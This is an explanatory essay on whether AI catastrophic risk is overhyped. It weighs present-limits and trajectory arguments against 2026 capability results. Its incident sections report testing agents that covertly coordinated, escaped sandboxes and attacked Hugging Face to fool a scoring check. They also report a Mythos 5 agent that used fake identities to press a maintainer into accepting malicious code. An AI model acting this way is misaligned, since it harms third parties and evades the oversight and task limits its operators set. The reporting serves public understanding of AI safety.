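# Is AI risk overhyped if today's systems only produce text and pictures? Present ability, trends and the case for looking ahead

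## The two arguments and what they disagree about

Generative AI systems learn from large collections of data and produce new text, images, sound or video. They include image generators and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. In 2023 hundreds of industry leaders signed a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics. Alex Hanna, who researches AI and inequality, and the linguist Emily Bender responded in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that the extinction threat was imaginary and that the products were "text-synthesis machines" with no understanding of their own output. Since then, the disagreement has roughly been between people who find the alarm absurd given what the systems do now and people who point to how fast the systems are changing.

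### How the systems work

A language model is a generative system for text. It processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given a passage, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the end of the passage, and runs the model again on the longer passage. A page of prose takes several hundred rounds.

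The probabilities come from a neural network, a very large calculation with billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network and keep adjusting those numbers so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. Later they use reinforcement learning, which trains the network by reward, to favour answers that people rate highly or that pass an automatic check, such as whether the solution to a mathematics problem is correct.

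Many image generators make pictures by removing noise. Their developers add noise to ordinary pictures and train a network to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with random noise and subtracts a little of what the network predicts, many times over, while a written description steers the predictions. Other generators build a picture token by token, much as a language model builds a sentence.

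An agent is a model run in a loop. The model writes a line of text, such as a command to list the files on a computer. A second program carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes another line. The model still produces only tokens, but some of them now have effects. One model can also run as many agents at the same time, each with its own task. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, an interview with Yascha Mounk, Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, describes a thousand agents as one program doing a thousand things in parallel.

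Here, "AI risk" means catastrophic risk, the chance that people misuse AI or lose control of it and cause harm on the scale of a society or of humanity. The term can also cover smaller harms, such as a faked voice on a phone call. Extinction is the most extreme catastrophic risk. Someone can think extinction is far-fetched and still accept catastrophic risk, for example by expecting an AI-assisted attack that kills a hundred thousand people.

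### The present-limits argument

The case for calm, with its steps written out, runs as follows.

1. Today's AI only produces text and pictures.
2. Text and pictures cannot cause a catastrophe.
3. Special-purpose software, built for one kind of task, does most useful work, so nobody needs general systems.
4. Nothing shows that much more capable systems are coming soon.

Therefore the alarm is overdone.

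The argument combines claims made by different people, and few critics hold all four premises. Premises 1 and 2 describe the present, and only premise 4 extends the conclusion to future systems. Without it, a reader could accept that every system now in use is safe and still have no reason to be calm about the systems of 2028.

Premise 3 is about whether general systems are worth building and doesn't directly address how dangerous they would be. It supports the conclusion only if companies will not build what nobody needs. It can even support the opposite policy, because if narrow software does most of the useful work, halting general systems would forgo few benefits.

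### The trajectory argument

The reply has three premises.

1. The harm a system can do depends on its capability at the time of the harm, whatever its capability was when people debated it.
2. Capability is rising along a trend that people can measure.
3. Precautions take time to prepare.

Therefore people should judge the risk by the systems that will exist when a precaution takes effect, and start work before those systems arrive.

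The second and third premises interact. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every *D* months and a precaution takes *L* months to prepare. By the time the precaution is ready, the measure has grown by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*). If the doubling time is six months and the precaution takes two years, the measure grows by a factor of sixteen. With a doubling time of four years, it grows by a factor of only about 1.4 over the same period. The argument therefore depends heavily on these numbers, and a person can accept its logic without finding it urgent.

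The trajectory argument also does not imply disaster. Getting from "much more capable" to "deadly" takes more premises. The best-known attempt to supply them is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* lists the three premises that the book defends explicitly: a superintelligent AI (one far beyond human ability) could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. A reader can reject all three and still accept the trajectory argument.

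### Four separate claims

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from sliding between four claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

"Today's AI is harmless" is a claim about the present that the record of incidents can settle, while "AI will not get much better" is a forecast. A chatbot's silly mistake is some evidence about the first claim but almost none about the second, though people often cite it as proof of both.

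"Better AI will still be harmless" is a claim about the link between ability and danger, which test scores alone cannot establish. Kaplan holds a version of this claim without the forecast. Mounk introduces him as someone who does not belittle what AI can do and has argued at times that something like artificial general intelligence (AI with a human breadth of ability) may already be here. Yet Kaplan ranks extinction by AI with an alien landing, while accepting that people can misuse the systems and that the systems can do a great deal of damage.

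The last claim, "worry can wait", is about timing. Its most familiar version comes from the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who compared fearing killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Waiting could be reasonable even if the technology will one day be very dangerous, provided the danger is distant and precautions can be taken quickly. But if precautions take years, waiting could be a mistake even when the danger is fairly unlikely.

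### The dispute of September 2026

All four claims came up within days of each other after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). He added that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development.

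Coxon makes the trajectory argument in his thread. He wrote about what the systems "will soon be" and predicted that they would be able to hack anything and acquire real power. His reason was that "progress is not slowing". He also wanted early precautions, and wrote that preventing a global race might take costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). In the long version of the thread in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish report, he says warning shots gave him some hope of agreement among American companies. One came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. He told the Wall Street Journal that on the current course things could be out of control by the end of 2027, according to Reporter.gr's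 *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that Coxon was correct. Alignment science is research on making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans "within the next decade", and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

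Much of the coverage missed the differences between the two statements. Coxon reported that colleagues believed extinction *could* come by 2030, but gave no probability. Hubinger gave a probability, but for the period to about 2036. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combined these into a chance of more than 10% by 2030, a stronger forecast than either man made.

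In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Emily Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had offered no documents, no examples of negligence and nothing for a regulator to act on. That is a fair objection to a whistleblower, but it does less to weaken the trajectory argument, because outsiders can measure what released models do without a leak. The weak point is the further step from capability to extinction, where Coxon left much open to criticism.

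#### The TechCentral.ie column

A columnist at the Irish technology site TechCentral.ie made the plainest present-limits case, arguing that "today's AI technology" could not bring about the end of humanity. The columnist said a language model has no mind, memory or mental model of the world, so it cannot reason or decide to wipe anyone out. This argument relies on premise 1, that AI only produces text and pictures, and premise 2, that such output cannot cause a catastrophe.

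This argument doesn't answer Coxon, who had made a claim about systems that do not exist yet. The columnist also concedes that autonomous weapons and easier design of weapons of mass destruction are possible routes to disaster, but sets them aside because humans would be to blame. Yet misuse by humans is half of what catastrophic risk means. In response to the claim that AI "cannot reason", the blogger Scott Alexander points out in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If that doesn't count as reasoning, then saying that a system cannot reason tells us little about what it can do.

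#### Gary Marcus

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of language models, disagreed with Coxon on different grounds. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he grants that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually but denies that they are now. He does not believe that they are trying to take over or will be any time soon. He argues that even a superintelligent machine with a motive would need some way to kill every last person, and he has never seen anyone carefully work out how it could. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares made the best attempt and that it fails.

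So Marcus relies on the "not soon" version of premise 4 and on the claim that better AI will still be harmless, which he limits to extinction. He doesn't need premises 1 and 2. His demand for a worked-out path to extinction is reasonable, but it doesn't address lesser catastrophes. He also doesn't think worry can wait. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes an earlier post in which he disputed Coxon's timing but found the picture of thinking inside the companies plausible and disconcerting. By October he was warning on television that AI would lead to deaths and that self-regulation would not be enough, according to Nora Moriarty (2026) in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

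#### Philip Ball

The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, criticized the evidence. Hubinger's figure seemed to him "plucked out of thin air", and he noted that when CNN asked Coxon for a scenario that ends in extinction, Coxon pointed to the Hugging Face break-in. Ball, following the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, blamed that episode on OpenAI's poor security. His objection is a version of premise 4 based on the burden of proof, namely that nobody has shown that the feared systems are coming. In a longer essay for Prospect, he added a version of premise 3. He argued that artificial general intelligence is an arbitrary bundle of skills, and that the real successes come from models that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of protein molecules.

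Ball is right that Hubinger's number came without a derivation, but that is not evidence for a low number. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that forecasts of AI catastrophe vary widely "because we are clueless", and cluelessness is a poor basis for either reassurance or alarm. The newsletter Big Technology took roughly this position, calling the risk unquantifiable and the fears sincere, and advising against dismissing them.

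#### Motives and present harms

Some critics question the motives behind the warnings instead of addressing the premises. Paris Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, distrusts the warnings because they come from the industry, and the columnist at TechCentral.ie suspects that companies short of profits want rules that keep newcomers out. Forlini notes that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he left, shortly before an expected stock-market listing. This is evidence against the theory that the warnings are marketing. Even if the warnings do serve the industry's interests, they could still be true.

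Hardly anyone in the dispute claimed that today's AI is harmless. Ball lists fraud, deepfakes and sexual images of children among its harms, and Hanna and Bender had earlier listed wrongful arrests and discrimination in housing and health care. In Prospect, Ball also accepts that malicious users could use AI to disrupt essential internet services or, with more difficulty, to help build a biological weapon. These sceptics reject warnings of extinction, and several add that such warnings draw lawmakers' attention away from harms that already exist. That complaint could be justified even if the long-run danger were real.

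The argument turned to premise 4 in October, when Alexander answered an open letter from the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker had objected that intelligence is not a single quantity that can simply be increased, since any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models had been plainly better than the last. He conceded that improvement will level off eventually, but he knew of no good argument that it would do so at today's level or just below the human one. This is a strong answer to anyone who assumes that progress will naturally stop at the present level, though it doesn't show how fast the next generations will improve. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), published in November, separates AI safety from AI doom, much as Marcus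 and Kaplan do.

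## What a system that outputs text or pictures can do

Premise 1 of the present-limits argument, that today's AI only produces text and pictures, is almost literally true. Chatbots, coding agents and the language models that people have recently connected to robots all produce tokens. But premise 2, that text and pictures cannot cause a catastrophe, doesn't follow from premise 1. An output's effects depend on its quality and on who or what receives it, as well as on its format.

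The *format* of an output is its type, such as text or an image. *Ability* is what it takes to produce the right output instead of a plausible wrong one. *Access* is what the system can reach, such as a computer, a bank account or a person willing to follow instructions. An order to transfer money, for example, has a trivial format because it is just a short line of text. Writing a valid order takes ability, because the account details and the password have to be right. The order moves money only if it reaches the bank's payment system, which requires access.

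Hanna and Bender call language models "text-synthesis machines", a term that describes the format of the output. It applies equally to a model that writes bad limericks and one that writes working software for a power station.

### How a line of text becomes an action

The agent loop is the most common link between text and effects. Suppose someone asks an agent to free up space on a computer.

1. A program called a harness sends the model a passage of text. It contains the request and a description of the commands the model may use.
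2. The model continues the passage with a command to list the files by size.
3. The harness recognizes the command, checks it against any permissions the developer has set, and passes it to the operating system, which runs it.
4. The operating system returns the list as text. The harness adds the list to the passage and runs the model again.
5. The model now writes a command to delete the largest file, a video. The harness passes that on too, and the video is gone.
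6. The loop ends when the model writes an ordinary answer with no command in it, or when the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

If the person had asked a chatbot with no harness, the same deletion command would have appeared on the screen and the video would still exist. Whether the command runs depends on the developer's decisions at step 3. A cautious developer can make the harness require a person's approval before it deletes anything. The developer can also use a sandbox, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as an isolated virtual computer that carries out a model's actions, such as editing a presentation, while restricting their effect on the outside world.

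The loop also lets a model do more. A chatbot has to get a program right on the first attempt, whereas an agent can run the program, read the error message and try again, hundreds of times if the budget allows.

### Whether text limits ability

People write software, contracts, chemical procedures and machine instructions as text, and any digital file can be written as a string of characters. The hard part is finding the right string. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10^5000 different thousand-token passages, and almost none of them are correct proofs of a difficult theorem. A system that finds one can prove the theorem, whether or not it understands the result.

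Mathematical results from late 2026 show what a system that outputs text can do. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers) by the school method takes about n^3 steps. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true minimum to be 2. OpenAI published a faster method in October, and on 24 November it released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. With that exponent, doubling the size of very large matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method. November also brought a proof, found with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out.

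These proofs are text, and they settled questions that generations of mathematicians had failed to answer. So producing only text does not limit a system's ability to a harmless level. This counts against the usual reason for believing premise 2, that text-producing systems must be weak. But a proof does no harm by itself, and the proofs are weaker evidence about other kinds of work. Mathematical answers can be checked automatically during training, while no comparable check exists for running a laboratory or judging whether a stranger is lying.

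### Pictures and video

A convincing picture of a lamp on a table needs a shadow on the side away from the light, and the lamp has to hide the part of the table behind it. Video is harder, because a ball that rolls behind a sofa should come out at the other end at about the right moment, still the same size and colour. A generator might manage this by storing a huge number of surface patterns or by building some internal model of the scene, and we can only find out which through experiments.

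In *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023), Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg studied the image generator Stable Diffusion, which had been trained on flat pictures with no depth measurements. They took the numbers the network computes partway through making a picture and trained a simple formula to estimate from them how far away each part of the scene was. The formula worked even at early stages, when the picture still looked like noise to a person. When the researchers changed those internal numbers, the layout of the finished picture changed too, which is good evidence that the generator was using them.

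In the 2025 paper *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the company's video generator, Veo 3, could solve problems that nobody had trained it for. They gave it a starting image and a written instruction, and looked for the answer in the frames of the video it produced. In one test, the image showed a maze, and the model had to produce a video of a marker moving along the paths to the goal. Veo 3 solved 78% of mazes five squares wide at least once in ten tries, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. Because the system includes a language model that rewrites the instructions, the researchers also gave the starting images to a language model alone, which could not reliably solve the mazes.

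One success in ten tries is a generous standard, and a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of the ten videos is right. Ziyu Guo and colleagues, in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025), tested Veo 3 on a wider set of problems. They found it promising on short stretches of movement and on keeping a scene consistent, but weak on long chains of cause and effect and on strict geometry. They concluded that video models were not yet reliable reasoners on their own. The systems in both papers are now more than a year old.

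A picture, such as a deepfake, affects the world mostly through the people who look at it. For catastrophic risk, it matters more that drawing a scene and acting in one use some of the same abilities.

### Robots

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, could build detailed 3D models of houses and car transmissions, which made people wonder whether it could control a robot. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, an OpenAI employee gave it a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and within five iterations it painted an impressive Golden Gate Bridge from a reference picture. Earlier language models mostly passed general instructions to a second model that worked out the movements, but Astra could specify the gripper's exact positions. However, it paused for seconds before each movement, which is far too slow for most robot work.

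*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested whether language models could control a simulated humanoid by writing code that moved it. Each model had five practice episodes on each of ten household and industrial tasks. It kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then scored on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and lighting. The best of the nine models, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 scored episodes, as Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. It was flawless at playing a toy piano and working an abacus, and all nine models could steer the robot through a warehouse.

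The models were much worse at handling objects. None of them got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they put a total of five dishes in the rack. A separate controller also kept the robot balanced, which was a big help, since Anthropic had found in earlier tests that models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints themselves.

Models did worse on a harder test, Robots' Last Exam, published on 28 November. They had to finish whole jobs in simulated cafés, shops and laboratories, where one early mistake can make every later step impossible. With a simulated robot body, none of nine models finished any of the 16 jobs, according to Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, a Vietnamese report. With free-floating grippers instead of a body, Claude Fable 5.2 finished five. It also completed 46 of 80 short, separate tasks in which everything was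 already set up.

Some of this weakness comes from how the model is connected to the machine. In an experiment by Robocurve that Laurente-Ticong describes, Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original control software. With software that let it adjust speeds and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Even so, the present scores are reassuring about AI catastrophes that involve robots, though not about dangers that run through computers, where a model doesn't need to handle objects.

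### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest evidence of text having serious effects through programs comes from two incidents in July 2026, both during tests of hacking ability.

OpenAI was running a set of exercises called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into practice software and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some exercises were impossible by mistake. The company had meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents nonetheless found a way to leave messages for each other through a shared internal service. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also got onto the internet, and about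 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

By OpenAI's account, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Days later, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Hugging Face wrote the disclosure before it knew whose agents they were.

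No person told the agents to attack anyone. METR concluded that they seemed to be looking for information on how the exercises were scored, more than for the answers themselves. Many had already found the hidden string through a shortcut. But they reasoned that the scoring program would also check how they had got it, so they looked for ways to fool the check. OpenAI had never switched that check on, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, but continued anyway.

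METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had over a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The broad facts don't depend on METR's account alone, though, because the victim and the company responsible published their own.

The damage was far from catastrophic. Hugging Face used language models to help detect the intrusion and to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But if a system can break into a well-known technology company by writing commands, the fact that it only produces text is a weak reason to call it harmless.

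### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same month. It had run agents from seven models through a challenge on a simulated network 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

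In the most serious incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake online identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer recognized the deception and refused. AISI noticed the unusual traffic on 28 July, stopped the runs within an hour, and found no resulting real-world harm. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, so they are not independent evidence.

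AISI had made this easier by deliberately giving the agents internet access and switching off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents behaved the same way in other runs with correct instructions.

One charitable reading is that the model took the whole internet to be part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the situation in a simulation. They gave the model a summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead would do harm. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on grounds that didn't hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm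 real people. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that rewriting the summary to make clear that the target was a real person uninvolved in the test did not lower the rate of attack.

Models differ a good deal here. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript, and that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less pronounced problems in models from other companies. Whether a text-producing system does something dangerous with its access therefore depends partly on how its developer trained it.

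### Instructions to people

Text can also affect the world when a person follows it. The most common fear is that a chatbot could coach an amateur through making a biological weapon. Models score above human experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. These scores are weaker evidence for the fear than they may seem, because a written test doesn't measure whether someone can keep cells alive in a dish.

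*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a direct test of whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the ordinary internet. The novices then worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together stand in for building a virus from genetic material. The researchers had registered their analysis plan in advance. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

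This is the best direct evidence for premise 2. It deserves more weight than any number of written tests because it measured what people could do. It shows how much of laboratory work is manual skill that a beginner doesn't learn from a screen.

The AI may still have helped. Only four or five people in each group finished the core tasks, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a gap that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (some harm) to 2.62 (a large benefit). The trial also tested beginners using models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show how much a 2026 model would help a trained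 biologist, who already has the manual skill and may lack only the knowledge.

The AISI incident is also relevant to this route, because the agent tried to get people to do things for it. The attempt also failed, because a person was paying attention.

### Who supplied the access

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that the text had no effect until people connected it to other systems. OpenAI built the sandboxes, and AISI opened the internet connection. On this view, the incidents are failures of computer security, which is roughly what Ball and Mitchell argued about Hugging Face, and the remedy is to stop giving chatbots that access.

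The objection is right about the causes. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled what happened, and it has since tightened its controls on internet access. The objection also gives the present-limits argument a better second premise, that text-producing systems cannot cause a catastrophe *with the access people give them*. But safety then depends on how carefully everyone manages access, and the record on that is poor. AISI granted internet access deliberately and did not foresee how the agents would use it. In four other incidents that Anthropic has described, a testing partner's mistake put Claude on the open internet after Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no connection. At OpenAI, the agents exploited weaknesses in a service they needed for ordinary work, and so got access that nobody had meant to give them.

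The advice to withhold access also conflicts with what people now buy these systems to do. OpenAI sold Astra on the claim that it could do anything a person can do on a computer. AISI (2026) notes in its October follow-up that people increasingly use models for long, unsupervised tasks. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* says that people can now give an agent access to any digital tool, and predicts that the same will become true of robots. An agent that can't work with files, send messages or run programs is of little use to an office, so "only text" describes a shrinking share of the technology's use.

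Ordinary use differs from these tests because the companies leave their hacking filters on in the products they sell. AISI also found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. This gives good reason to doubt that an office assistant will soon attack a stranger's servers, but less reason for confidence about models whose weights anyone can download, because whoever runs such a model decides whether it has filters. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to reach comparable hacking ability soon.

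## Whether special-purpose software is enough

One way around the problem of access is to use special-purpose software, which can often work without the open internet, instead of general-purpose models, which each handle many kinds of task. Premise 3 of the present-limits argument is that such software is enough. This premise combines three claims.

1. Ordinary hand-written programs already handle most computing tasks.
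2. Narrow trained systems, which learn one kind of task from data, will handle the rest.
3. So nobody will have a reason to build general systems.

Ordinary programs are enough for most tasks if we count how often each task runs. Payment systems, spreadsheets and phone networks follow instructions that programmers wrote line by line, and adding up a column of figures doesn't require a language model. The answer changes if we count kinds of task instead. A payroll program may run ten million times a year, but it does only one kind of task. Finding out why one employee's pay was wrong comes up rarely, differs each time and usually goes to a person. Companies still pay people to do a lot of work that ordinary programs have not taken over.

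### The market for narrow systems

Don Howard, a philosopher of science at the University of Notre Dame, made the economic case for special-purpose software on his blog after Elon Musk told American governors in 2017 that AI was an existential risk. He noted that Tesla and Waymo were working on driving, Google on translation and IBM on medical diagnosis. Each product served one domain because that "is what the market demands", and he saw no advantage in efficiency or cost from making AI universal. He added that most people are bad at most tasks, such as playing the piano, and took this as proof that specialized intelligence is almost always better.

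This was a fair description of the products of 2017, but Howard was wrong that nobody was trying to build universal AI. DeepMind, which made the Go-playing program that he credits to Microsoft, had pursued general AI since its founding in 2010. The products have changed too. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* compares Claude Fable 5.2 with its rivals on programming, business workflows and robot control, and Anthropic now sells all three abilities in one model. A person who practises the piano for ten years has less time to learn surgery, but developers can train one network on both subjects and run as many copies as they like, although a larger network costs more to run.

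Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), in *AI Dangers*, gave a more technical version of the argument. They observed that recent advances had come in narrow tasks such as image recognition, and that almost all of them depended on supervised learning, in which the training examples are labelled with the right answers. Most of the world's data is unlabelled, so they regarded both learning without labels and general AI as a major open challenge. They also pointed out that engineers often do better by designing for a task than by imitating the brain, just as they build jets instead of machines that fly like birds.

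Dubhashi and Lappin had identified a real obstacle. Pretraining on text overcame it, because the right answer at each step is the next token in the passage. Developers could therefore train on far more data than any team could label, and that data covered many kinds of task. The comparison with jets still holds, but it doesn't favour narrow systems, because language models are general without being copies of the brain.

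### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) sets out the most detailed alternative to a single general agent. Its basic unit is a service, which LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* describes as a system that performs a particular task within fixed limits on what it produces, what it may use and how long it takes. Translating a document is a service, but making as much money as possible, indefinitely and by any available means, is not, because it has no such limits.

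Drexler observes that people value AI systems for the services they perform, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. No single service needs every ability. Developing a new service involves defining its function, designing it, testing it, releasing it and improving it with use. AI can increasingly automate that work too, making development itself a service. Together, the services could eventually do everything a general agent could. Drexler calls this "comprehensive AI services", and intends "comprehensive" to cover as much as "general" does in "artificial general intelligence". If he is right, there is little practical reason to build a general agent.

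Drexler also thinks that separate parts are easier to control. Engineers can test each component by itself, limit the information it receives and restart it from a saved state. They can also have independently built systems check each other's proposals. He argues that strong optimization for a bounded task leaves a component with no resources for anything else.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face pose a difficulty for this last point, because each had a bounded task. Drexler could answer that these were general models with far more knowledge and access than the task required, which his design is meant to avoid. Still, giving them bounded tasks did not confine their behaviour to those tasks.

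Drexler's model does little to support the present-limits argument, because he expects the services to reach a superintelligent level. He writes that they would make general agents easier to build, and that such agents will probably arrive unless someone actively prevents it. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. He disagrees with other forecasters about how people will organize very capable AI, but he largely takes its arrival for granted.

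Developers have since combined elements of both designs. Hindustan Times describes an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked for a prototype operating system. Over eight days, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents that wrote, tested and reviewed code. The resulting system starts up on a laptop. Splitting the job into limited pieces resembles Drexler's scheme, but here a general model managed the split.

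### Why tools tend to become agents

A system can be narrow or general, and either kind can be an agent or a tool. A tool gives people information and lets them decide how to act on it. A self-driving car is a narrow agent, while a chatbot with no harness is a general tool. Some people who accept that general models are useful have hoped to keep them as tools.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to explain the idea. The software scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can ignore it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Since programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work like Google Maps and to be much safer as a result.

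Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives two reasons to expect people to build agents as well as tools. One is economic. Suppose a model takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to check it. Even an infinitely fast model would only cut the total from ten minutes to one. In general, if checking takes a fraction *h* of the total time, faster software can speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/*h*. As the model gets faster, *h* grows, and removing the person saves a larger share of the remaining time. The pressure to remove the person is severe in high-frequency trading, where a person who accounts for half the delay limits the firm to twice its present speed.

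The person's contribution can also shrink. Dubhashi and Lappin wrote in 2017 that the strongest chess player was a human team using computers. By Gwern's account, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, had begun to decide more and more of these teams' games about ten years earlier. People's role then shrank to preparing opening moves.

Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system better at learning and reasoning. An agent can choose which data to study, look something up or spend longer on a hard problem. It can also choose not to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool. Language models are a partial counterexample, because they learned most of what they know in pretraining, from text they didn't choose. But being able to run a program and read the error message has since made them much better programmers, which fits Gwern's argument.

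The economic argument has held up better. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that companies are making their models more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow this. So people could keep humans in charge of important decisions, but they would have to accept somewhat slower and more expensive work, and their competitors might not accept the same limits.

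### General methods and shared skills

People often cite the computer scientist Richard Sutton to explain why one broad system should outperform a collection of narrow ones. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. Researchers tend to work as if computing power were fixed, so they try to improve systems by building in human knowledge of the task. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use the extra power overtake the hand-built ones. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, a set of notes on the essay, lists chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples.

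However, Sutton's lesson is about methods, and a general method can produce a narrow system. DeepMind's later Go programs learned by playing against themselves, with very little human knowledge built in, but a network that had learned Go could only play Go. The history is therefore strong evidence against hand-built expertise, but much weaker evidence against narrow systems that learn from data.

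The case for broad models over special-purpose ones depends on different tasks requiring the same skills. For example, reading a contract and fixing a program both require keeping track of what each name refers to. A narrow system has to learn this from examples of its own task, which may be few, while a broad model can learn it from all its training data and apply it to tasks that rarely appear in that data.

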